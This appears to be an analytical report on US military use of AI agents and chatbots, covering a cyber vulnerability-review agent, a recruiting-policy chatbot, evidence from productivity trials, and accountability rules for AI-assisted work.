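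Other Army plans go further. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents* (2026) describes Project Griffin, which is meant to produce agents that read network sensors and act against attackers automatically. For now, Army Cyber Command leaves decisions about risk to people. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in August that "humans are all responsible for risk," DefenseScoop reported. This is a rule about authority, so the hours people spend on these decisions will remain in the workflow even if a model could make them reasonably.

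### An invented 100-hour task

The following example and its hours are invented. A division's staff spend 100 person-hours (the total hours worked by everyone involved) on each monthly review of vulnerability scans. The task starts when they request the scan files and ends when a supervisor approves the plan for fixing the flaws, so it doesn't include installing the fixes.

| Step | Hours before | Hours with the agent |
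|---|---:|---:|
| Collect scan files and inventories from the units | 3 | 3 |
| Merge the files and match machines to owners | 24 | 0.5 |
| Match flaws to orders, deadlines and last month's list | 28 | 0.5 |
| Draft instructions for each unit | 20 | 0.5 |
| Draft the status report and list of overdue fixes | 18 | 0.5 |
| Check the work | 3 | 6 |
| Decide priorities and exceptions | 3 | 3 |
| Brief the supervisor and get approval | 1 | 1 |
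| **Total** | **100** | **15** |

The four matching and drafting steps fall from 90 hours to two, a cut of almost 98 percent. The agent does the work in those steps, and the remaining two hours are for loading files, starting the agent and dealing with anything that stops it. If the agent only halved the time for those steps, the total would be 58 hours instead of 15.

Checking takes twice as long as before because the staff no longer see the errors they used to catch while doing the work. Even so, if the merged list has 600 entries, six hours allows only 36 seconds for each. At two minutes each, checking would take 20 hours and the whole task 29. The staff could stay within six hours by checking every serious flaw and a random sample of the rest, but some errors in the minor entries would get through.

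The result also depends on where the task ends. If 20 of the original 100 hours had gone to installing fixes by hand, an agent that only read and wrote documents couldn't have brought the total down to 15. Net savings would also subtract the time spent building and maintaining the agent, which the table leaves out.

Cuts this large are easiest to believe when almost all the work is reading and drafting. Fortune (2026) reported a claim by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. That 97.5 percent cut is very close to the one for the four steps in the table, though it is unclear from his remark whether the five hours include checking the report.

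If the Fort Campbell figures are person-hours for the same task before and after, the steps that the agent left unchanged took at most 15 of the original 100 hours. This suggests that the workflow was mostly paperwork, with little hands-on repair or open-ended hunting for intruders.

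## AI tools that answer recruiters' policy questions

The 101st developed the Fort Campbell agent with Capt. Ryan Hetrick's team, according to *美軍導入AI工具加速網路作業 聊天機器人助招募者解讀繁瑣政策* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of an article in the trade publication MeriTalk. The summary also reports Hetrick's remarks on how the team works, so he was almost certainly the November speaker. His task force builds tools in Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform as well as on the GenAI.mil portal, so the agent was not necessarily built on GenAI.mil.

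The summary also covers Staff Sgt. Star, the recruiters' chatbot. It gives before-and-after times for the Fort Campbell agent and the Spot Report Agent, a tool for the White House's FIFA World Cup task force that cut the work on a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. It gives none for the chatbot, though more is public about how the chatbot works.

### Staff Sgt. Star

The name goes back to 2006, when the Army put a virtual assistant called Sgt. Star on GoArmy.com to explain the recruiting process to people thinking of joining. Staff Sgt. Star, which serves recruiters instead, is part of the Accessions Information Environment (AIE), the Army's recruiting software, and the AIE office built it in under three months, Dietz reported in July.

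The chatbot draws on recruiting regulations, policy documents and guides to Army systems. A recruiter can ask which waiver an applicant needs (a waiver is formal permission to enlist despite something that would normally disqualify them) or how to fill in the form. Without the chatbot, the recruiter would look through manuals or call a help desk. Jeffrey Faulkner, AIE's deputy product lead, told Dietz that recruiters should see the chatbot as "their one-stop shop for authoritative information."

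In July the chatbot had about 12,000 authorized users, and the Army expected as many as 28,000 as early as November. *Army exceeds recruiting projections, revamps approach, harnesses AI* (Lacdan, 2026) still gave the figure as about 12,000 on October 8, and no later count is public. The number probably depends on how quickly AIE spreads, because recruiters can only open the chatbot through AIE. AIE runs on a Salesforce platform and went first to a recruiting battalion of the Ohio National Guard, according to the U.S. Army's *AIE’s digital transformation yields real results*. Recruiters in Indiana were still learning to use AIE this January (Raduka, 2026, *Modernizing the front door*). The Army hasn't published how many of the authorized users ask the chatbot questions, or how often.

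Lt. Gen. Johnny Davis, who leads Army Recruiting Command, said in the autumn that the Army had piloted the chatbot. He and Faulkner want it to eventually carry out tasks, which would make it an agent. It could then fill in the form for the wrong waiver before the recruiter noticed the mistake.

Lacdan's title puts the Army's recruiting success next to its use of AI, but there is no evidence that one caused the other. The Army met its active-duty target in May, four months early, and Davis pointed to promotions and bonuses for recruiters and the return of an old slogan. *The Army doesn't need volume anymore. Now it's looking for 'precise' recruits* (Nieberg, 2026), an account of Davis's December 2 call with reporters, doesn't mention AI. A chatbot that looks up rules was unlikely to change enlistment totals much. Better measures of its effect would be the number of calls to the help desk,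 the time a recruiter spends on a question, and the share of waiver requests returned because of errors. The Army has published none of these. It also hasn't named the model, listed the documents or given an error rate.

### Why enlistment rules are hard to look up

The main enlistment rules, including those on age and criminal convictions, are in Army Regulation 601-210. Medical standards are in a separate Pentagon instruction that applies to all the services. Recruiting Command also sends messages that change procedures between editions of the regulation. A recruiter whose applicant is 38, had asthma as a teenager and has an old conviction may need to consult all of these.

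The applicant usually can't tell whether the recruiter's answer is correct. Someone told that a conviction disqualifies him may give up, even though a waiver was available or he didn't need one. If the recruiter wrongly says he qualifies, an official may reject his file weeks later, after he has given notice at work. If nobody notices the error until after he enlists, the Army can treat the enlistment as erroneous and discharge him.

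### How retrieval finds an answer

Staff Sgt. Star appears to use retrieval, although Dietz writes that it is "trained on authoritative recruiting resources." He says developers upload documents, spreadsheets, PDFs and images, and remove files that go out of date. If the model had learned the rules through training, deleting a file wouldn't remove them. The Army hasn't published the design, so what follows describes the usual way to build such a system.

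Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. A 200-page regulation might become 600 passages of about 200 words each. If a split separates a rule from its exception, a search may find only the rule. Builders reduce this problem by letting passages overlap and by attaching the chapter heading and date to each one.

A second, smaller model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the recruiter's question. The software compares the question's list, *a*, with each passage's list, *b*, usually by computing

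cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. With two-number lists, a question at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.99 against a passage at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.22 against one at (0.1, 0.9), so the first passage is a much better match. Many systems also run a keyword search, because searching by meaning is a poor way to find an exact form number.

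The software gives the language model the question, the best five or ten passages, and an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite them. The model writes an answer with a label after each claim, and the software turns the labels into links. Unless the builder adds a separate check, nothing at this stage tests whether the cited passage supports the claim. It isn't public whether Staff Sgt. Star shows citations.

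### A waiver question

Imagine that a recruiter types, "My applicant is 38 and has one conviction for marijuana possession. Which waivers does he need?"

He needs no waiver for his age or his conviction, though both would have been obstacles a year earlier. When the Army revised Regulation 601-210 in spring 2026, it raised the maximum enlistment age from 35 to 42 and dropped the waiver requirement for a single conviction for possessing marijuana or drug paraphernalia.

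A correct answer depends on the search finding the current passages on age and marijuana convictions, and on the model correcting the question's assumption that a waiver is necessary. A good answer would be that neither fact requires a waiver under the current regulation, with a link to each passage. It would also include a question about any other convictions and a note that the applicant's medical history needs a separate check. The recruiter could confirm the answer in a couple of minutes by opening the two links.

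### How the answer can go wrong

The most likely error is that the model accurately summarizes a rule that no longer applies. If last year's edition is still in the collection, its passage on marijuana waivers may match the question better than the current text does, because the question contains the word "waivers" and the new rule is less likely to mention them.

The AIE developers remove the old file, which fixes this when a new edition replaces the whole document. This helps less when a message changes one paragraph of a long regulation, because the rest of the regulation is still in force. Someone then has to edit the paragraph or attach a note to it. If they only upload the message, the search may return the old paragraph without the change. Copies of a rule also turn up in training slides and question-and-answer sheets, which a developer may forget to remove along with the regulation.

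Missed exceptions are harder to prevent. Suppose our applicant also has several minor convictions from his twenties, such as disorderly conduct. Enlistment rules also require a conduct waiver for a pattern of smaller offences, so he may need one after all. The recruiter asked only about marijuana, so the search may not return the passage about patterns. Retrieving more passages helps a little. It would probably help more if the chatbot always asked a short list of questions before answering about waivers, since experienced waiver staff ask such questions too.

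An answer can also cite a real passage that doesn't support it. The chatbot might answer correctly that the marijuana conviction needs no waiver but link to the paragraph on age. The wrong link does no harm here, but a wrong answer that cites a real paragraph looks just as well supported, and a busy recruiter may not open the link.

An Army employee describes such errors in *How AI augments, not replaces the Army professional*, a U.S. Army opinion piece reposted by MilitarySpot. He found AI a great help in searching regulations and laws, but had seen it name the wrong one a handful of times, and wrote that "sometimes it completely makes stuff up." He was writing about general tools, including Microsoft's Copilot Chat. A chatbot with a curated set of recruiting documents should make up regulations less often.

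### Error rates in legal research tools

No one has published an accuracy test of Staff Sgt. Star. The closest evidence comes from law, where companies sell retrieval tools that answer questions using statutes and court decisions. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2025) asked three such tools and GPT-4, a general model without retrieval, more than 200 legal questions and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

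The retrieval tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4. The best of them, Lexis+ AI, answered 65 percent correctly. Some of the errors were of kinds that would also trouble a recruiter. One tool stated a constitutional test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. Some questions were written to include a false assumption, much like the recruiter's question about waivers.

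Those rates are not a good estimate for a recruiting chatbot. The researchers chose difficult questions, while many recruiters presumably just want to know which form to use. A collection of recruiting rules is also much smaller than American case law, and the tests date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. The tests are still relevant because they showed that retrieval reduced errors without eliminating them, even in products whose makers had advertised them as nearly free of hallucinations.

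Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested people using such tools rather than the tools alone. In their randomized trial, 127 law students worked on six legal tasks, some with a retrieval tool, some with a reasoning model (which works through a problem at length before answering) and some with no AI. Both tools made the students more productive on most tasks. Work done with the reasoning model contained more invented material than work done without AI, while work done with the retrieval tool contained about the same amount. The retrieval result is encouraging for Staff Sgt. Star, which also gives its answers to a person who can check them. But the students were producing written work for assessment, and a recruiter talking with an applicant may check less carefully.

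Even a low error rate could matter at the Army's scale. If 12,000 recruiters each asked the chatbot one question a week and it got 2 percent wrong, it would give 240 wrong answers a week. Both the question rate and the error rate are invented, but the AIE office could replace them with real figures fairly easily by running a few hundred old help-desk questions through the chatbot and having waiver specialists mark the answers.

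### GAMECHANGER

GAMECHANGER, an older Pentagon tool for a similar problem, searches policy documents from across the department and is built on its Advana data platform. It began as a search engine, so a user who types "travel claims" gets a list of relevant documents and passages and reads them to find the answer. It can also show which policies refer to one another, which helps users find exceptions in documents they didn't know about.

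Using a search engine is slower than asking a chatbot, and people who don't know the official terms may search for the wrong thing. But a search engine displays the original text, so it can't introduce errors by paraphrasing a rule. It can still list an outdated policy first. For questions that decide whether someone may enlist, the safest tool is probably a chatbot that shows the full policy paragraph next to its answer, so recruiters can check it in seconds.

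### The Human Resources Command's agents

Once recruits join, their questions about assignments, promotions and records go to the Army Human Resources Command. In August, Salesforce (2026) announced that the command had selected the company's AI agents to help soldiers, veterans, civilian staff and families around the clock. The company says the agents will answer routine questions, summarize case histories and find relevant policy in approved Army sources. It says complex matters, including those about benefits, can still go to the command's specialists, who keep the authority to decide.

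Nearly everything public about these agents comes from Salesforce, which won a $5.6 billion Army contract in January. *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026) attributes even the news of their approval to the company. When it announced the contract, Salesforce said it was giving 3,000 of the command's employees and soldiers an AI support agent each. By August, company officials had identified more than 1,500 cases a day in connection with the new agents, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. That figure is an estimate of the possible workload, made before the agents had a track record, so it doesn't measure how many cases they resolve correctly.

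MeriTalk reported that the approval is at Impact Level 5, the same level as Agent Designer's. The approval concerns how well the system protects data, so an agent that meets the standard can still give a sergeant the wrong rule about a promotion.

These agents also have to recognize which questions are routine, a difficulty that Staff Sgt. Star mostly avoids. A widow who asks how to change her address seems to need only a form, but if she has remarried, the change may be part of a question about her survivor benefits. A specialist might think to ask about this, but an agent that treats the request as routine would answer it and close the case without a specialist seeing it. Recruiters at least know they are asking about a rule and have enough experience to doubt an odd answer.

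The command's one published time saving comes from a different tool and a different kind of work. The command needed to update 30,000 position descriptions, which Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said would have taken 45 people 30 days by the usual method. AFCEA reported that three people finished in under two weeks using the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, one of the Army's own language-model platforms. That cut the work from an estimated 1,350 person-days to at most 42, or by about 97 percent. But even if the three had worked eight hours a day for 14 days, they would have had only about 40 seconds for each description, compared with more than 20 minutes under the old estimate, so they can't have read them all closely. That may be acceptable for position descriptions, which staff can correct later, but 40 seconds is too short to check a waiver decision against the regulation.

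## What the fall from 100 hours to 15 measures

A fall from 100 hours to 15 saves 85 hours, or 85 percent of the original time, and makes the work about 6.7 times as fast. An error in the reported hours would affect these figures differently. If the job really takes 20 hours with the agent, the time saved falls only from 85 percent to 80, while the speed falls from 6.7 times the original to 5.

If the original job took only 70 hours, the percentage cut would drop slightly, from 85 to 79. But the hours saved, which matter more to a short-handed staff, would drop from 85 per run to 55.

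### Person-hours and elapsed time

The biggest unknown is whether the figures are person-hours or elapsed time. Suppose five soldiers used to work 20 hours each over the same few days, a total of 100 person-hours, and one soldier now does the job with the agent in 15. (The inputs here and in the examples below are invented, except for the 100 and the 15.) Labour has fallen by 85 percent, but the commander gets the product only 25 percent sooner, after 15 working hours instead of 20.

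Elapsed time can also fall while the soldiers' workload barely changes. If the job took 100 hours on the clock, a little over four days, the staff may have spent 60 of those hours waiting for units to send in their files. An order to send files the same day could then save more time than any agent. Elapsed time matters in cyber work because an attacker can use a flaw until someone fixes it. But finishing sooner is a different benefit from freeing soldiers for other jobs, and the Army would need to know which one it is getting.

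### What the 15 hours may leave out

The 15 hours could come from one good run. Suppose the unit has used the agent ten times, and eight runs took 15 hours while the other two took 60 because a file arrived in an unfamiliar format. The average would be 24 hours, a cut of 76 percent. That would still be an excellent result, but the average would be the better figure for planning next month's work.

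The 100-hour figure is a round number, so someone may have estimated it from memory, although a speaker could also have rounded a measured 97 or 104. People asked how long a tedious job used to take may think of the worst month and overestimate. Records the staff kept before anyone planned to build an agent would give a better baseline.

Checking is probably the easiest work to leave out of the 15 hours, because the agent's draft looks finished before anyone has checked it. Each hour left out lowers the reduction by one percentage point, so if 20 hours of checking were missing, the true total would be 35 hours and the reduction would be 65 percent instead of 85.

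Some evidence from programming suggests that review can take more time as drafting gets faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. A division's staff might avoid this if an experienced person can judge the agent's output quickly. To find out, they would need to record the reviewers' hours as well as those of whoever runs the agent.

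The comparison also depends on the two products being equally good. If a supervisor rejects one in five of the agent's products and the staff redo it by hand, each run takes an average of 35 hours (15 plus a fifth of 100), the same 65 percent cut. The agent might also do better work than tired people matching lists by hand, in which case the hours alone would understate its value. No public source describes the quality of the Fort Campbell product before or after the change.

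### When the agent pays for itself

Someone also has to build the agent and keep it working. If each run saves 85 hours, then

net saving after *n* runs = 85*n* − hours spent on building and upkeep

Suppose the agent took 300 hours to build, or just under four weeks of work for two people, and needs no upkeep. Three runs save 255 hours, and the fourth brings the total to 340, more than the time spent building it. If each run needs those 20 extra hours of checking, it saves only 65 hours, and the total doesn't exceed 300 until the fifth run.

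How often the job comes up matters more than either assumption. If it comes up monthly, the agent saves more hours in the first four months than it took to build. In the first year the unit spends 300 hours building the agent and 180 running it, compared with 1,200 hours doing the job by hand, a 60 percent cut. In later years the cut returns to 85 percent, minus any time spent on upkeep. If the job comes up once a year, recovering the build time takes four years, and by then most of the soldiers who helped build the agent will probably have moved to other posts.

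A tool that cuts a task's time by a larger percentage can still need more uses to recover the time spent building it. The Spot Report Agent, the World Cup tool, cut the time per report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, or by 92.5 percent. That saves only 18.5 minutes per report, so a similar tool that took 300 hours to build would have to produce 973 reports to save that many hours. A busy operations centre might write that many, and a simple report tool may take far less than 300 hours to build.

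### Reports to Congress and job descriptions

Other officials have claimed larger time savings than the one reported at Fort Campbell. Emil Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that took five hours instead of 200, which is 40 times as fast.

His wording answers one question the Fort Campbell statement leaves open. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as referring to "200 hours of staffing time," so the baseline is probably person-hours. But he was describing what a report "would otherwise take," which sounds like an estimate rather than a timed comparison. He also talked about loading "all the papers" into the tool and having it write a draft. Somebody had already written those papers, and a report to Congress usually passes through several offices before it leaves the Pentagon. If the 200 hours cover that whole process and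 the five hours cover only the draft, the two figures measure different jobs.

Michael's report is annual, so a tool built only for that report would save 195 hours a year. The savings could be larger across all the defence reports Congress requires. Rogelberg cites a count by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of about 1,400 in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If a tool cut each one from 200 hours to five, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, or about 131 working years. The reports surely vary too much in length and difficulty for that to be a forecast.

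Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report in about a week and had called it their best in five years. His account at least mentions quality, but the team was judging its own work, and he didn't say how long earlier reports had taken.

The Army's claim about job descriptions has a clearer arithmetic problem. U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) reports that the Army used the platform to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, and estimates that a person would need ten minutes for each, "amounting to 50,000 hours (or 5.7 years)." The 50,000 hours is right, but the 5.7 years assumes someone works around the clock, every day. At 2,080 hours a year, the usual figure for a full-time job, the work would take one person about 24 years.

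So the article understated the labour in its comparison by a factor of four. According to its title, the platform wrote the article itself, and evidently no editor caught the error. The claim also compares a calendar week with 50,000 hours of labour, so the saving can't be calculated without knowing how many people worked on the descriptions that week. If ten people worked 40 hours each, they had under five seconds per description, which is too short to read one.

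Garciga's figures for the Human Resources Command's 30,000 position descriptions imply that each took about 22 minutes by the old method, compared with ten minutes in this account. The figures may come from the same project, in which case the Army's public accounts differ tenfold on the amount of work and more than twofold on how long each piece took by hand. The platform may still have saved an enormous amount of labour, but it would be unwise to rely on the baseline.

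### How far people misjudge their own speed

The best evidence on this point comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers list real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the programmer could use AI. The average task took two hours.

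The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20 percent.

The slowdown is out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude models from early 2025 and were working on code they knew extremely well. The gap between what they believed and what was measured is more relevant to Fort Campbell, and soldiers could check for one by logging their hours as the programmers did. The programmers recorded their time on each task, including corrections after a colleague's review, and those records contradicted their overall impression.

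The programmers overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. An error of that size would reduce the Fort Campbell saving from 85 percent to 45 percent, which would still be large. This adjustment is crude, since people may judge a change from 100 hours to 15 much more accurately than a change of a few minutes.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the original group's time by 18 percent and the new group's by 4 percent. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect on either group, or slowed it by up to 9 percent.

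METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial had trouble including the work where AI helped most. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, especially since METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI, a 90 percent cut that is slightly larger than Fort Campbell's. These figures are estimates too, so they make such savings believable but don't show how common they are.

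### Trials in offices and government

The closest published trial to the Fort Campbell case tested a Microsoft agent for administrators who set the rules for who can log in to an organization's systems and under what conditions. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) randomly gave some of 162 administrators access to the agent. The tasks included merging overlapping login rules, finding gaps in the recommended rules and adding new users to the right ones.

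At equal accuracy, people with the agent took 43 percent less time. The reduction ranged from 31 percent for finding gaps to 60 percent for merging rules. Reductions of that size would leave 40 to 69 hours of a 100-hour job. Adjusting for accuracy matters because someone who gives up on a hard task also finishes quickly. Without that adjustment, total time fell from about 62 minutes to 40, or 35 percent.

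Even with the agent, people had difficulty finding the gaps. They scored 0.46 on a scale where 1 means finding every missing rule and listing no wrong ones, compared with 0.15 for people without it. In a real network, the agent would have made the work faster and much better, but the results would still have fallen well short of what a security officer would want. Microsoft ran this trial on its own product, using freelancers and a simulated small organization, so it may overstate the time saved in an Army unit with older systems and more rules.

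*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, by Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), shows how much the result can depend on the task. 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland either answered questions about a long insurance document or analyzed a dataset, and some, chosen at random, used a tool based on GPT-4o. With AI, the average time on the document task fell from 50 minutes to 33, and the answers scored 17 percent higher. On the data task, the people with AI were no faster and scored 12 percent lower.

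The document results also varied by question. The tool helped when the answer was in one section, but people using it did worse on questions that required details from throughout the document. Reviewing vulnerability scans poses the second problem on a larger scale, because it requires matching entries across several files. The weakness may not apply at Fort Campbell, since GPT-4o is now an old model and an agent can use ordinary software for the matching, but it is a good reason to test the agent on those matches.

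A trial in Colorado is the most directly relevant to before-and-after claims. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a tool that drafts questions for people claiming unemployment benefits and for their former employers. Eight state officials worked through old benefit claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. All eight found the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers found no clear improvement in quality.

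The reviewers also compared new questions with the ones the state had originally sent. They preferred the AI's unedited drafts in 54 percent of cases and the originals in 31 percent. They also preferred questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56 percent to 26, so the result for the AI's drafts doesn't show that the tool improved on what officials could write without it. The officials in the trial may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew they were being studied.

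Something similar could have happened at Fort Campbell. To build the agent, soldiers and experts would have had to go through the procedure step by step, and they may have dropped a redundant form or fixed the inventory. Some of the 85 hours saved would then come from a better procedure, which the unit could have adopted without the agent. The Colorado tool used a small model that the state could run on its own secure system, so its lack of any time saving is weak evidence about a newer agent, but the problem with comparing new work against old records applies to any model.

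### Why a whole job changes less than one task

Suppose five soldiers share a monthly 100-hour task. It takes 1,200 of the 10,400 hours they work in a year, or about 11.5 percent. Cutting the task by 85 percent saves 1,020 hours, which is just under 10 percent of their working time. A 10 percent saving is well worth having, but it would make a much less striking announcement. The general rule is

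cut in the whole job = share of time spent on the task × cut in the task

Even if the agent did the task instantly, the soldiers' total hours would fall by only 11.5 percent. They would still have meetings, training, broken equipment and other duties.

Large studies of office workers show much the same pattern. Microsoft and 66 companies randomly gave half of 7,137 employees an AI assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 31 percent less time on email, which saved them 3.6 hours a week, or 9 percent of a 40-hour week. Averaged over everyone given access, including those who rarely used it, the saving was 1.3 hours, or about 3 percent. Time in meetings didn't change significantly, since one person can't shorten a meeting alone.

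British government trials found modest savings too. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimated that users of the same assistant saved 19 minutes a day, or about 4 percent of a normal working day. The evaluators compared users with non-users but relied on staff's own estimates and had no measurements from before the trial. It is also unclear how they calculated the 19 minutes, because they report larger savings for searching alone and for email alone.

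*Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) describes how the Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 M365 Copilot licences for three months. Most users saved some time, mainly on writing, but some tasks took longer than before. The evaluation found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025).

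These studies measured a general tool's average effect across whatever work people were doing. A task force does the opposite when it looks for a slow, repetitive job and builds a tool for it. That is a sensible way to help a unit, but it means the 85 percent figure can't represent cyber work in general or predict how much time the next agent the task force builds will save.

People also tend to do a task more often when it takes less time. If the five soldiers start running their monthly review every week, they will spend 780 hours a year on it instead of 1,200, a saving of 420 hours. Multiplying 85 hours by 52 runs would give a saving of 4,420 hours, but most of that would come from reviews that nobody would have done by hand. The extra reviews may catch flaws sooner, but they aren't worth 85 hours of labour each.

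A METR survey of 349 technical workers found signs of this. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks it has made easy but that weren't very important, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small research dataset. All these figures are self-reports, and METR's own staff, who know how unreliable such estimates can be, gave the lowest ones.

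### The case for a saving this large

None of the controlled trials found a cut near 85 percent, but most used tasks that made a cut that large unlikely. The tasks usually took minutes or a couple of hours, and people spend much of a task that short reading the question and working out what to do. A 100-hour job often takes that long because it repeats the same few steps hundreds of times. The staff have to understand those steps only once, and an agent can then save time on every repetition.

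The trials also mostly used general assistants or older models. The Fort Campbell agent is for one workflow, and the soldiers who do the work helped build it. In METR's trials, the original group went from a 19 percent slowdown to an estimated 18 percent saving within a year, and models have improved a great deal since.

More recent programming data also suggest large time savings. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the code that engineers contribute to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of working days, one engineer produced code that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours to write without AI. For someone working eight hours, that cuts the time by more than two thirds. Epoch used AI models to estimate how long the code would take without AI, and the engineers work at OpenAI. Even so, cuts of the size reported at Fort Campbell look achievable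 on suitable work.

Army intelligence adviser Paul Damchik sees a similar divide between kinds of work, according to Mitchell's November account for DefenseScoop. Damchik considered automated target recognition a clear success. He said that analysts once needed days or months to train themselves and each other, and that models now learn the job in a fraction of the time. That saving is in training, so it can't be compared directly with the time one workflow takes. He still doubted automated intelligence analysis, where he said the technology had been continuously overpromised.

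Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said AI was most useful for taking people off "non-value activities." His examples came from personnel and logistics. Neither official gave hours. A cyber workflow that mostly involved matching records and drafting documents would resemble the work Hardiman described. If the workflow depended on guessing what an intruder meant to do next, Damchik's doubts would apply and an 85 percent cut would be much harder to believe.

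### The Navy's method for documenting savings

The Navy has a procedure that would answer some of these questions. In March 2026 it told its commands, in a memo, how to record time saved with AI. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition* lists four steps:

1. Time a routine workflow without AI.
2. Time the same workflow with AI.
3. Check that the output is still good enough.
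4. Enter the results in a central Navy portal.

The order matters because a unit that times the old method first doesn't have to reconstruct that time later. The Fort Campbell statement gives a number for each of the first two steps and nothing for the third. A Navy memo doesn't bind the Army, but the task force could publish the same information in a few lines.

The published steps of the Navy's method also have gaps. They don't cover building time, the number of runs, or whether reviewers' hours count. They compare new work with old, as the task force presumably did, so they can't separate the agent's effect from that of tidying up the procedure.

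The bigger weakness may be that the Navy has made this a contest. Sailors, Marines and civilian staff submit their savings to a department-wide scoreboard, and the Navy promises in its memo to recognize those who achieve "the greatest measurable time savings," AFCEA reports. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer and a co-author of the memo, called it "an ROI contest," referring to return on investment. Contestants have a reason to time the old method on a bad day and the new one on a good day. Submissions will also tend to be successes, since few people will enter a tool that saved nothing. Requiring commands to register a workflow before they build the tool would help with both problems.

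Fanelli has also said that the Navy judges its investments by their effect on speed, cost and operations "where we can measure against the previous baseline," according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. Measuring that baseline for a long job takes many hours. Timing three full runs by hand would take a division's staff 300 hours, as many as building the agent in the example above, so a unit might understandably rely on memory instead.

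A smaller test is possible if the job consists of many similar entries. The staff could do a random tenth of them by hand, in roughly ten hours, and have a different group do the same entries with the agent. A supervisor who didn't know which group had produced which list could then mark the errors in both.

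## Who checks the agents, and how they can fail

A supervisor who approves an agent's list of network flaws takes on some responsibility for it. So do the soldier who ran the agent, the commander who let the unit use it, and the official who accepted the security risk of the system it runs on. The military has published rules for all of these people, though the Army wrote most of its own rules before GenAI.mil opened.

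### Who answers for an agent's work

The clearest public rule for the portal is in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message sent to all Marines in January. The message doesn't bind soldiers. It requires users to verify any output before using it officially and holds them accountable for whatever they make with it.

The Army has a similar general rule for its soldiers. Under the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), a memo with no fixed end date, users are responsible for "products and decisions made with the assistance of Gen AI," but not automatically for what a tool produces. A sergeant isn't at fault just because an agent drafted a false sentence, but becomes responsible for it by putting it in a report. The Army tells users to "distrust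 and verify all outputs prior to use" and to label documents that contain AI text.

The same memo discourages commands from banning these tools and makes each command responsible for identifying who builds, owns and uses them. The U.S. Army's *Army Low-Code/No-Code Development Guidance* (2025), which covers tools that people build with little or no programming, assigns more specific roles. An application owner maintains the tool and controls access to its data, while a senior leader or commander accepts the risk. Its list of approved platforms doesn't include GenAI.mil, which opened more than four months later. A unit could sensibly assign the same roles for an agent built in Agent Designer, but it is unclear whether the Army requires it to.

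The authorizing official accepts the security risk of a system and doesn't vouch for each document it produces. Under the low-code guidance, the official approves a platform once and every application on it inherits the approval. This lets a soldier build a tool in an afternoon, possibly without any security official ever looking at it.

The U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025) gives corps commanders this authority for networks that units take into the field, but they may accept risk only inside their own firewall. They may not delegate the decision, yet the memo lists the XVIII Airborne Corps's signal staff as the authorizing official for the corps and its divisions. The decision for the 101st's own network therefore belongs to the corps, but it isn't entirely clear who in the corps makes it.

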